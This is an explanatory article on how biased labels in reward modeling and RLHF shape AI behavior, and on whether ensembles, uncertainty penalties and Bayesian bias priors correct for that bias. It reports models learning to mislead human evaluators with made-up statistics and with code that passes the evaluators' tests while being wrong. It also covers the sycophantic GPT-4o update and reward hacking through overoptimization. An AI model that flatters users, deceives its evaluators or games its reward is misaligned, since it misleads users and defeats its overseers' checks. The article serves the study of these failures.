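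AI judges have biases of their own. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that looked likely to make an AI judge favor sycophantic answers. Claude Opus wrote the grading rubrics from instructions that did not mention sycophancy. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the researchers trained one small Llama model on scores from a judge that used this rubric, and another on scores from a judge that used a rubric favoring the opposite.

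After 1,000 training steps, the models trained toward the 20 values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for the models trained toward their opposites. The difference was in this direction for every value, and the average had grown from 0.3 points at step 10. The effect is modest, and the values were chosen to produce it; 20 randomly chosen values gave differences in both directions. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can bias a model's behavior, but not how often this happens in practice.

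When a single AI judge supplies every label, the pool has one member and its quirks become b, however many labels the developer buys.

### Higher approval without more correct answers

Raters' mistakes do more damage once a system trains on them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using tasks with known answers. They distinguish correctness, the human verdict and the score the model trains on, which correspond to V, L and the learned reward r. Their models had only 7 billion parameters and are now years out of date, so the effect sizes may differ in current systems.

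In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could write and run their own tests. Each evaluator saw a question only once and didn't know whether the output came from the model before or after RLHF.

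For question answering, the researchers tried one reward model trained on human judgments of similar arguments and another trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they imitated human checking by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study found that people wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
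|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss. (The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

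The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators in the first case, 76% in the second and 90% in the third, so the averages were not produced by a few gullible evaluators. People also did not try less hard. Evaluators of the programs spent slightly longer on those written after training, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

A majority vote would have made the problem worse. If every wrong answer had the same chance of approval and evaluators judged independently, a majority of five would have approved 33% of the wrong answers before training with the task-specific reward model and 77% afterward.

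Wen and colleagues report that before training, arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent, and some started in favor of one option and ended in favor of the other. After training, the arguments were more coherent and included more convincing made-up evidence, such as false statistics. Wrong programs became harder to read but passed all the tests that evaluators wrote. In one example, the program written after training passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version, yet only the later program fooled the evaluator.

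The time limit accounts for part of this. The passages ran to about 5,000 tokens, more than most people can read in three minutes. The official answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so V in this experiment is also a human judgment, made with more care. But the people whose judgments trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit either, and the model that learned from them still became better at misleading others. A model trained on correctness instead gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when it was wrong.

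The experiment measured bias on the outputs training produced, not on the answers the reward models had learned from. The usual remedy for that kind of shift is to collect fresh labels on the new outputs, but here many labels from the same kind of evaluator would have produced a narrow posterior around the wrong verdict for many of the wrong answers.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI began to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, four days after starting to release it. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI first wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and gave a fuller account a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

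The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considered the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But user feedback can favor agreeable answers, and the company believed its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new model generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers, a different group of labelers, warned that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, so the company had to choose between favorable numbers and a few people's impressions. It relied on the numbers, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

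Those user trials rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The update had been trained on the same kind of label, so the trials were likely to share its bias. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews controlled experiments in which people also favored sycophancy. Participants rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use them again. They also trusted sycophantic models more and considered them less biased.

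The episode is weak evidence about the size of b. OpenAI published no measurements, and the update combined several changes, including some to memory, each of which may have contributed. The company's diagnosis is also only an early assessment. But the episode does show that a leading developer, with more feedback than almost anyone else, released a model that its users rated favorably and then concluded that those ratings were misleading.

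### Are regular errors catastrophic?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that biased ratings would be fatal if a sufficiently powerful AI maximized them. In point 20 of *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he says that raters' errors are "regular, compactly describable, predictable", so the best model of their ratings also predicts the errors. A system that maximizes those ratings will then favor situations that cause people to rate it too highly.

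There is evidence that real labels depart systematically from what was wanted. A regression by Sharma and colleagues predicted people's choices from 23 features about as well as a large neural network did, and agreement with the user was one of the strongest features. Random errors are much less of a problem. A neural network can learn to recognize handwritten digits even when noisy labels outnumber correct ones by twenty to one, provided that no single wrong label is as common as the right one, a condition that a shared bias can violate.

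It is harder to say whether the result is fatal. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue about point 20, opens with a participant who accepts that the ratings will be biased but asks why this would be lethal. The participant reasons that if a reward model is slightly off in some places, people should lose some value there and keep the rest.

The other participant replies that "bias" is a misleading word for the problem, because it suggests ratings that are nearly right. A reward model that is slightly off everywhere would be fine, but in many situations human ratings are nowhere near what people want, which is dangerous.

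A short calculation supports the distinction. Suppose that the bias is never larger than ε in either direction, for any possible answer. Let x* be the answer with the highest true value and x̂ the one with the highest average label. Then

V(x̂) ≥ L(x̂) − ε ≥ L(x*) − ε ≥ V(x*) − 2ε.

However hard a system searches for high ratings, it loses at most 2ε compared with the best possible answer.

A small average bias gives no such protection. Suppose the labels of ordinary answers are unbiased, and the true values of those answers follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One answer in a thousand is a convincing fake, with a true value of −2 and an average label of 5. The average bias is then only 0.007. A system that picks the highest-rated of 10 answers gets a true value of about 1.5 on average, because the 10 rarely include a fake. A system that picks from 10,000 almost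 always chooses a fake, with a true value of −2.

Other kinds of bias do less harm. If b and V are independent across answers and normally distributed with equal variance, an answer that leads in L will on average lead in V by half as much, no matter how hard the system searches. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because techniques for making an answer convincing are most useful when the answer is wrong.

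Each pattern appears in the experiments. In Wen and colleagues' study, approval rose by 6 to 14 points with almost no gain in correctness, which looks more like the case with fakes. Sharma and colleagues found a milder pattern when they used Claude 2's preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers. Picking from more answers reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured, but the same preference model did better when prompted to value truth.

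The dialogue relies on everyday examples. The second participant recalls a theme park where waiting in line took up 95% of the visit but only about 30% of the memory, so a rating given afterwards would be far too favorable. The first participant once set a goal of reading as many pages a day as possible and drifted toward lighter books. Choosing what to read is an ordinary situation, so this example counts against the idea that ratings and metrics fail only in strange new ones.

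The first participant then makes a more substantial objection. Given a trillion varied examples of happy situations, a capable AI might learn a concept of happiness that is right in every respect people care about, even if it is unclear in borderline cases. It might conclude, for example, that computer emulations of people can be happy too, which this participant would accept. The second participant agrees that an AI would probably form a roughly human concept of happiness, even without labels, and that the outcome might be fine if developers could make that concept the AI's goal. But this participant thinks training on ratings would more likely give the AI the goal of scoring well in the rating process. The two disagree about how strong models generalize from flawed labels, which cannot be settled by measuring the labels alone.

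## What do uncertainty estimates for reward models catch, and what do they miss?

To make training on flawed labels safer, many researchers try to use uncertainty estimates to identify which of a reward model's scores are unreliable. They subtract a penalty from the score of any answer the reward model is unsure about, so that a language model gains little from producing it. The penalty works against mistakes that differ from one reward model to another. It has no effect on a mistake that every reward model learned from the labels, and it can push the language model toward answers that contain that mistake.

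### Where the error bars come from

An ensemble is useful only if its members differ. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, copied one pretrained language model several times, gave each copy a randomly initialized output layer, and trained each on a random half of the comparisons. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained every member on all the data and varied only the random seed. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds. This takes far more compute, but the resulting reward models differ more.

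Versions that use less compute share most of the network. One method in *RewardUQ* trains several small networks on top of a single frozen language model, with an extra training term that keeps each one near its own random starting point so that they stay diverse. Another, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one model several times, switching off random parts of it on each pass, and measures how much the scores vary.

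Comparisons between answers determine only the differences between their scores. Two reward models in an ensemble can therefore agree on every ranking while one scores an answer 2 and the other scores it 7, which would look like disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by training each model to keep the sum of the two scores in a pair close to zero.

A Bayesian output layer needs only one network and gives the uncertainty √(zᵀH⁻¹z) from earlier. To save computation, *RewardUQ* omits from H the weight p(1 − p) for each training pair, where p is the predicted probability of the labeler's choice. Restoring those weights would not make the uncertainty sensitive to wholesale errors in the labels, because reversing every label only changes each p to 1 − p, which leaves the weights unchanged.

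### One formula behind the penalties

Coste and colleagues compare three ways to turn an ensemble's scores into a single reward. Mean optimization takes the average, μ, and worst-case optimization takes the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted optimization takes μ − λσ², where σ² is the variance of the members' scores and λ sets the size of the penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues also try subtracting the standard deviation σ instead of λσ².

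These look like separate rules of thumb, but Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three that Coste and colleagues use from one formula. Let p(r) be the distribution of plausible rewards for an answer. Imagine an adversary who can replace p with a less favorable distribution Q, but pays β for each unit of Kullback-Leibler divergence between Q and p. The answer's score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

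score = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β K(Q, p) } = −β log E_p[e^(−r/β)].

The adversary's best choice multiplies p(r) by e^(−r/β) and rescales it, which moves probability toward low rewards. As β grows, the penalty for moving probability keeps the adversary close to p, and the score approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the probability on the lowest reward, so the score approaches the lowest member's. If p is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the score is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is uncertainty-weighted optimization with λ = 1/(2β). Subtracting a multiple of σ instead is equivalent to making β proportional to σ.

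If eight of the ten models in an ensemble give an answer a 4 and two give it a 1, the mean is 3.4, the variance is 1.44 and the lowest score is 1.

| β | Exact score | Bell-curve version, μ − σ²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.32 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 2.43 | 2.68 |
| 0.25 | 1.40 | 0.52 |

In the last row, the bell-curve version is lower than any member's score. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the ensemble's scores could justify a value that low. They still recommend the bell-curve version as the default, because five or ten members are too few to estimate the finer shape of p. With five members, even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of about 71%.

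RLHF already uses a coefficient, β, that sets how heavily training penalizes a language model for drifting from its starting point. Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same value for both coefficients by default, so that developers have one fewer setting to tune, though they note that the two can differ.

Hahami and colleagues also derive a version in which uncertainty raises the score, by averaging over the reward distribution without an adversary. For a bell curve, the score becomes μ + σ²/(2β). The penalty for uncertainty therefore comes from a decision to guard against errors that a language model could exploit, not from Bayes' rule itself.

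The formula also shows what happens to a bias that every member shares. If b is added to every plausible reward, then

−β log E_p[e^(−(r + b)/β)] = b − β log E_p[e^(−r/β)].

The score rises by exactly b for every value of β. Using the mean, the worst case or a variance penalty doesn't reduce a shared bias, and neither does making the rule more pessimistic. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the score is "only as informative as the posterior" behind it. They recommend better calibration, for instance by training on how strongly labelers prefer one answer instead of just which one they choose. That would give a more accurate picture of L.

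### Mistakes that ensembles catch

When a language model trains against a fixed reward model, its score usually keeps rising, but the real quality of its answers often rises for a while and then falls as it finds answers that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this overoptimization. Measuring it requires a second, more trustworthy source of ratings. Human ratings are expensive, so Coste and colleagues followed an earlier design and used a larger "gold" reward model in place of human raters.

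The researchers' gold model, which had 7 billion parameters, compared pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts and chose the better one in each pair. In one condition, the researchers reversed 25% of these choices at random to imitate disagreement between human labelers. They trained smaller reward models, with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on the choices. They then optimized answers against either a single reward model or an ensemble of five, and used the gold model to score the results.

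In best-of-n sampling, a system generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score. With this method, the worst-case and variance penalties prevented overoptimization even at n = 12,500, while the plain mean prevented it only when the labels were clean. All three rules ended up with better answers than a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where the penalties alone reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for drift, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented it. With a single reward model, the coefficient had to be 0.2, and answer quality dropped noticeably.

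This is good evidence that ensembles catch the errors of individual reward models. Each member misjudges unusual answers in its own way, so an answer that exploits one member's errors will usually get a lower score from another. Coste and colleagues explain the worst-case rule similarly, saying that it prevents overoptimization as long as at least one member does not overestimate the true reward.

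The experiment cannot test what happens when the labels are biased, because the gold model both supplied the labels and graded the results. Its preferences were correct by definition, so V and L ranked every pair the same way. This holds even with a random quarter of the choices reversed, because the better answer in each pair still wins 75% of the time and enough labels recover the right ranking. The gold model came from AlpacaFarm, which trained it on human preferences, so it may well have learned to score long or confident answers higher. If so, the experiment would have counted added length and confidence as real improvements.

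The researchers could test for label bias with a small change to the design, adding a length bonus to the gold model's scores when it chooses between answers but not when it grades the results. Every ensemble member would then learn the bonus, and the condition for the worst-case rule would fail on every long answer.

### Mistakes that every member makes

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference labels for two of their three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and acting as a helpful assistant. For the third, they rewarded news summaries for being factually consistent with the article. At each of three model sizes, they fine-tuned each of five pretrained models five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task.

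The 25 models performed almost equally well on held-out data. The largest ones predicted preferences between Reddit summaries with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But on both human-preference tasks, two reward models built on different pretrained models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. An ensemble can use this disagreement. In best-of-n sampling with Reddit summaries, the summaries chosen by an ensemble of separately pretrained models beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that shared its pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. Averaging the ensemble's scores usually worked about as well as more cautious ways of combining them, and taking the lowest score was generally worse.

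Those win rates come from a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues worried that it would share the smaller models' errors, so they also evaluated the outputs with PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model that had not seen those preferences. Ensembles still beat single reward models, but the PaLM 2 evaluation showed more overoptimization during reinforcement learning, so the larger reward model had made the results look better than they were.

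They then looked at what reinforcement learning had done to the answers, and found several changes that the ensembles had failed to prevent:

- The assistant turned about half of its answers into lists. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in the preference data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the longest passage they copied from the post doubled too.
- News summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

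The members of each ensemble agreed that these changes were improvements, so there was little disagreement to penalize.

These failures have different causes. Lists were equally common among the answers labelers preferred and those they rejected, so labelers showed no obvious preference for them. The reward models apparently all extrapolated in the same wrong direction. This error is a gap between the learned score and L, and new labels on answers full of lists could close it. The labels did contribute to the failures with summary length and copying, because labelers slightly preferred summaries that were longer or copied more, and training exaggerated both preferences.

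The case of the missing numbers is more like that of the hospital software that predicted costs. The reward models for the summarization task had learned to judge whether one text follows from another, and a short, vague summary is less likely to contradict its article. The labels may have been entirely accurate about factual consistency, but readers presumably also want an informative summary. Disagreement among the models about consistency would not reveal that the reward leaves this out.

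Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data. They call for methods that account for distance from the preference data. A Bayesian output layer does this to some extent, because √(zᵀH⁻¹z) grows when an answer has features that did not vary in the training pairs. Such a method might have flagged the flood of lists, but it would not flag a familiar kind of answer that labelers consistently overrate, because such answers are close to the training data.

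Another approach is to build resistance to bias into the prior. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, compute an answer's reward as a weighted sum of factors that can't be negative, using the same weights for all answers. The priors favor solutions with only a few active factors. They intend this to suppress superficial cues such as length and style, and they report less overoptimization and better performance on unfamiliar data than with the usual reward models.

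A prior like this can keep the reward model from picking up a cue by accident. But the training objective still rewards factors that help predict labelers' choices. If labelers choose longer answers because they are longer, a length factor is one of the few that the objective favors keeping.

### Does disagreement point to the errors?

The value of an uncertainty estimate depends on whether it is higher where the reward model is wrong. To test this, Gleave and Irving trained an "oracle" reward model on their full set of human comparisons between summaries, then trained ensembles on labels sampled from the oracle's predictions. Because they knew the oracle's exact probability for each pair of summaries, they could calculate the error in an ensemble's prediction and compare it with how much the ensemble's members disagreed.

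The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that disagreement ranks the errors perfectly. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so the weakness was specific to its estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues' later findings with separately pretrained members are consistent with this explanation.

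The main model in that experiment had 417 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The correlation rose modestly with larger models and larger ensembles. *RewardUQ*, which is much more recent, tests models with up to 32 billion parameters and finds that no method was best across all its datasets and model sizes. Starting from a language model that had already been trained as a reward model often mattered more than the choice of method. The benefits of increasing model size tapered off, which the paper attributes to overconfidence in the larger models.

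Both evaluations measure error against labels. Gleave and Irving's oracle was trained on human choices, so any mistake that labelers made consistently was treated as correct. Their paper mentions an earlier project in which Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 comparisons between summaries and their system learned to copy the opening sentences of the article. Ziegler and colleagues attributed this to time pressure, which led labelers to prefer copied text because they could quickly be sure it was accurate. An oracle trained on those comparisons would score copying highly, and a reward model that was uncertain whether copying was good would be counted as wrong.

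The main score in *RewardUQ* goes up for confident predictions that match the dataset's labels and down for confident ones that don't. The paper counts a prediction as confident if the two answers' uncertainty intervals don't overlap.

Suppose 10 of the 100 labels in a test set are wrong. A reward model that confidently reproduces all 100 labels gets the maximum score of 1. A reward model that confidently picks the better answer in all 100 cases gets 0.62, because its 10 disagreements with the labels count as confident errors. How much this matters in practice depends on how many labels are wrong in RewardBench, the test set. Since RewardBench's labels come from a different source than the training data, the test can reveal a bias that only one of them has, but not a bias they share.

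The exchange between Jiménez and colleagues and *Can we trust our models* has the same limit. In Jiménez and colleagues' artificial example, the ensemble members agreed on a wrong curve because their shared data and training method biased them all in the same direction.

The reply proposes a test of whether an estimate of epistemic uncertainty can be trusted. The test groups inputs for which a model gives the same distribution of predictions, and checks whether the average prediction matches how often the label occurs. If it does, the variance of that distribution also equals the average squared error of the individual predictions. In image recognition experiments, methods with similar accuracy differed considerably on this test, with Monte Carlo dropout doing well and random forests doing badly.

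Both papers treat the distribution of labels as the truth. For pictures of cats and trucks, this hardly matters, because almost all the labels are right. It matters more in the earlier example of a short answer and a long one, where unbiased labelers would pick the short answer 62% of the time but actual labelers pick it 43%. Suppose a three-member ensemble predicts 40%, 43% and 46%, and labelers pick the short answer 43% of the time in every case where it makes those predictions. The reported variance and the average squared error against the labels are both 0.0006, so the ensemble passes the test. But the average squared error against the unbiased 62% is 0.0367, about 60 times as large.

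### Disagreement between annotators

Singha adds a second warning signal, the disagreement between people who rate the same action. The method was designed for reinforcement learning in general, so it scores an action in a given situation instead of an answer to a prompt. In its published settings, the score is

J = μ / (1 + σ_m + σ_h),

where μ is the ensemble's average estimate of the action's value, σ_m is the standard deviation within the ensemble, and σ_h is the standard deviation between annotators.

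The justification is the earlier assumption that some increasing function f(σ_m, σ_h) bounds the expected gap between the proxy and the true reward. Shared bias makes this assumption either false or useless. Suppose annotators all overrate some action by 1.5, and have rated it so often that both kinds of disagreement are close to zero. For the bound to hold, f must be at least 1.5 where disagreement is lowest, and therefore everywhere else too, since f is increasing. The bound is then true, but it no longer picks out the actions with small gaps. The score J barely discounts the overrated action, because its denominator is close to 1.

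The experiments do not cover this case. In the simplest one, an agent moves around a grid that contains a goal worth 10 points and a trap that offers 4 points but is harmful. By the end of training, ordinary Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, entered the trap about 16 times per episode. With the uncertainty discount, the number fell to about zero. On a larger grid with three traps, the discount reduced trap visits by 93.6%.

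The annotators in these experiments are three computer programs, which the paper describes in two ways. In the main text, the first gives steady estimates close to the true cost, the second has a mild, consistent bias toward traps, and the third rates traps erratically. In the appendix, all three report the true reward plus random noise that averages zero. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 for the first annotator and 0.3 for the second. For the third, it is 1.0 at traps and 0.2 everywhere else.

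Under either description, the simulation itself makes the annotators disagree most at the traps. With the appendix's numbers, the typical σ_h is about 0.61 at a trap and 0.22 elsewhere. The appendix's annotators also have no label bias, since their noise averages out. The main text includes one biased annotator, but the other two don't share that annotator's preference for traps, so the bias shows up as disagreement. A harder test would give all three annotators a mild, consistent preference for traps.

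Singha also ran the method without the annotators' disagreement, and trap visits rose only to about 4. Disagreement within the ensemble therefore accounted for much of the reduction in trap visits. That disagreement should shrink as an agent gains experience of a trap, though, if the rewards it observes there are consistently good.

The paper acknowledges in its limitations section that synthetic noise doesn't capture the cognitive biases and fatigue that affect real feedback. Its impact statement adds that if feedback systematically encodes discriminatory preferences, the method will "preserve these biases while becoming robust to their inconsistency". This happens because the method filters out disagreement and keeps whatever its annotators agree on.

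### A penalty that picks the worse answer

Uncertainty penalties can do worse than miss a bias. Suppose a system has to choose between two answers:

- Option A has a posterior mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.02. Its true value is 2.
- Option B has a posterior mean of 3.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Its true value is 3.8.

Option A is the overrated answer from earlier, with 10,000 labels. Option B is a less familiar answer with the equivalent of about 16 labels, and its labelers happen to be unbiased. The table shows how different rules score them.

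| Rule | Option A | Option B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.50 | 3.80 | B |
| Mean minus half the variance | 3.50 | 3.68 | B |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 3.48 | 3.30 | A |
| Worst of five members, on average | 3.48 | 3.22 | A |
| Singha's discount, no annotator disagreement | 3.43 | 2.53 | A |

A system that ignored its uncertainty would choose B and get 3.8. With a penalty of one standard deviation, it would choose A and get 2. The choice changes once the penalty exceeds 0.625 standard deviations. A penalty of half the variance, which worked best for Coste and colleagues with best-of-n sampling, is too small to change the choice here, but a penalty of more than 1.2 times the variance would change it.

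Caution is reasonable if the labels are unbiased. Option A would then be worth 3.5, and the system would be giving up 0.3 points on average to avoid the risk that B is much worse than it looks. With the bias, the same decision loses 1.8 points. A stronger penalty doesn't help, because lowering A's score to its true value of 2 would take a penalty of 75 standard deviations, which would lower B's score to −33.7.

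In the example, the overrated answer is the familiar one. If the overrated answers are unfamiliar, an uncertainty penalty helps, as it did in Coste and colleagues' experiment. Overrated answers can also start out unfamiliar and become familiar. An ensemble might at first have been unsure about some of the misleading arguments in Wen and colleagues' study. After training on new labels from the same kind of evaluator, the penalty would favor many of those arguments over unfamiliar alternatives.

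### Which labels would the system ask for?

The other main use of uncertainty estimates is active learning, in which a system chooses the examples that people label next. This is useful because labeling takes so much time. Gleave and Irving calculate that 100,000 comparisons, at five minutes each, take more than four years of full-time work. A common strategy is to have people label the examples on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most, since those labels should be more informative.

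Gleave and Irving tested whether ensemble variance could help choose which comparisons to label, using about 93,000 human comparisons between summaries and a limit of 4,096 labels. At each step, the system drew 16 comparisons at random and requested the label for the one that looked most informative. Choosing by ensemble variance did no better than choosing at random. Neither did picking the comparison whose outcome was hardest to predict, or letting a randomly chosen member of the ensemble decide. An earlier study found that a similar variance method helped in about three quarters of its simulated robotics tasks and Atari games, so the result depends on the task and the model. Gleave and Irving also caution that a system able to generate new pairs, instead of picking from a fixed set, might benefit more.

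Better uncertainty estimates could make active learning more efficient at discovering L, and would also make it more reliable at avoiding further labels on option A. If individual labels scatter by 2 points, one more label on option B would reduce its posterior variance by about 0.015, more than 350,000 times the reduction of about 0.00000004 from one more label on option A. A system that always requests the label with the larger expected reduction would request nearly 10,000 labels on B before requesting another on A.

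Looking for surprising labels instead of high variance wouldn't help either. Labels on A stay around 3.5, as the model predicts, so they aren't surprising. When the system eventually selects A for labeling, the same labelers rate it and again overrate it by 1.5 points.

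## Does it help to define the posterior over the true objective?

Ensembles, penalties and active learning all deal with uncertainty about L. An alternative is to treat V as the unknown. A developer would start with a prior over what people want and update it by Bayes' rule, treating each label as evidence. Inverse reinforcement learning works this way. It uses a person's behavior to infer a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation. The result depends on what the developer assumes about that person.

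### A model of the labeler

When V is the unknown, the likelihood in Bayes' rule models how a labeler rates an answer worth V. In the simplest model, the rating equals V plus random noise.

The analyst in the earlier example, where V is 2 and labels average 3.5, was already using this model, so calling the unknown V instead of L changes none of the numbers. After 10,000 labels, the posterior mean is still 75 standard deviations from the true value.

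The same thing happens with choices. Inverse reinforcement learning commonly assumes noisy rationality, in which a person picks each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. With two options, this becomes

P(person picks x₁ over x₂) = e^V(x₁) / (e^V(x₁) + e^V(x₂)) = σ(V(x₁) − V(x₂)),

which is the Bradley-Terry formula with V in place of r. In the earlier example of labelers who favor length, the posterior therefore still settles on the worse answer.

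*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) points out that noisy rationality allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones. The model interprets a repeated mistake as a preference. For example, it would infer that a chess player who loses every week with the same bad opening enjoys losing.

### Adding a bias parameter

A better labeler model includes the bias b as a second unknown. Suppose the analyst keeps the N(0, 25) prior on V and the noise variance of 4, and adds an N(0, 1) prior on b. Under this prior, the bias is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its magnitude is probably less than 2.

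Unlimited labels now establish that V + b = 3.5, and nothing more. A value of 3.5 with no bias predicts exactly the same labels as a value of 2 with a bias of 1.5, or a value of 5 with a bias of −1.5. The split between V and b therefore depends on their prior variances:

posterior mean of V = 3.5 × 25/(25 + 1) = 3.37,

posterior variance of V = (25 × 1)/(25 + 1) = 0.96.

The standard deviation is 0.98. Four unbiased labels averaging 3.5 would have given exactly the same posterior.

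To derive the general rule, let τ² be the prior variance of b. The average of n labels differs from V by the bias plus the averaged noise, which together have a variance of τ² + σ²/n. The average of m unbiased labels would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting these equal gives

m = σ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

As n grows, m approaches σ²/τ², the noise variance divided by the bias variance, so no number of biased labels can be worth more than this many unbiased ones.

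| Labels | Equivalent unbiased labels | Expected posterior mean of V | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 3.24 | 1.36 |
| 100 | 3.85 | 3.36 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 4.00 | 3.37 | 0.98 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 3.37 | 0.98 |

With unlimited labels, the 95% interval runs from 1.44 to 5.29, so it contains the true value of 2. That is an improvement, but the posterior mean has hardly moved toward 2 because the calculation attributes only 0.13 of the 3.5 points to bias. The analyst's distribution for the bias b started with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and ended with a mean of 0.13 and a standard deviation of 0.98.

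The bias parameter may not change what a system does, either. If all answers have the same priors, the posterior mean of V is 25/26 of L for every answer. The ranking stays the same, so a system that maximizes expected V will pick the same answer as one that maximizes L.

The choice can change if the system penalizes uncertainty. Earlier, a penalty of one standard deviation led a system to choose the familiar, overrated option A over option B. If each option also has an independent bias with a standard deviation of 1, A scores 2.50 and B scores 2.68, so the system correctly chooses B.

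The choice can also change if the developer expects more bias in some answers than in others. Suppose a confident answer has an average label of 3.5 and a plain one 3.2, and the developer assigns the bias a standard deviation of 2 for the confident answer and 0.5 for the plain one. The posterior means are then 3.02 and 3.17, so the plain answer ranks higher because of the developer's beliefs about labelers, despite its lower average label.

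### Antibiotics and sudden infant death

Epidemiologists have long experience with this problem, since they often rely on people's memories. Greenland (2009), in *Relaxation Penalties and Priors for Plausible Modeling of Nonidentified Bias Sources*, reanalyzed a study of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) that compared 775 cases with 797 controls. Among the mothers, 173 in the first group and 134 in the second recalled taking antibiotics during pregnancy. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of reported antibiotic use between the groups, is

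(173 × 663) / (134 × 602) = 1.42,

with a 95% interval from 1.11 to 1.83. The conventional reading would be that antibiotics are associated with a higher risk of SIDS.

The researchers wanted to know about actual antibiotic use, but they had recorded what mothers remembered. Greenland separates what the data can identify from a bias parameter that the data cannot constrain. In the simplest case, γ is the share of people who report an exposure, and θ is the amount by which γ exceeds the true share. The true share is therefore γ − θ, just as V = L − b. The probability of the data depends only on γ, so no test on those data can check whether θ is zero.

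The SIDS study has four bias parameters, one for each combination of a mother's report and her infant's outcome. Each is the probability that a mother in that category had really taken antibiotics. Suppose that, among both cases and controls, 60% of the mothers who reported antibiotics had taken them, as had 10% of those who reported none. The true odds ratio would then be 1.19. If the 10% were instead 15% among the controls, the same recorded data would give a true odds ratio of 0.92, and antibiotics would be associated with a lower risk.

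One way to deal with this is to choose a plausible range for the bias parameter and report every value of the target that the range allows. This set of values is called an ignorance region. For the labeled answer, a bias of at most 2 in either direction gives a region for V from 1.5 to 5.5, and more labels won't shrink it. Greenland objects that a sharp cutoff may exclude the true value, that a range wide enough to be safe may be useless, and that the method doesn't account for differences in plausibility within the range.

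Greenland therefore put priors on the bias parameters, based on what was known about recall. One prior gives a 95% probability that between 5% and 20% of control mothers who reported no antibiotics had in fact taken them. The estimated odds ratio fell to 1.19, with an interval from 0.37 to 3.42. The prior interval for the odds ratio had been 0.25 to 4, so data from more than 1,500 mothers had narrowed it only slightly. The variance from random error in the conventional analysis was only 5.6% of the new posterior variance, so a much larger study of the same design would have left the interval almost as wide.

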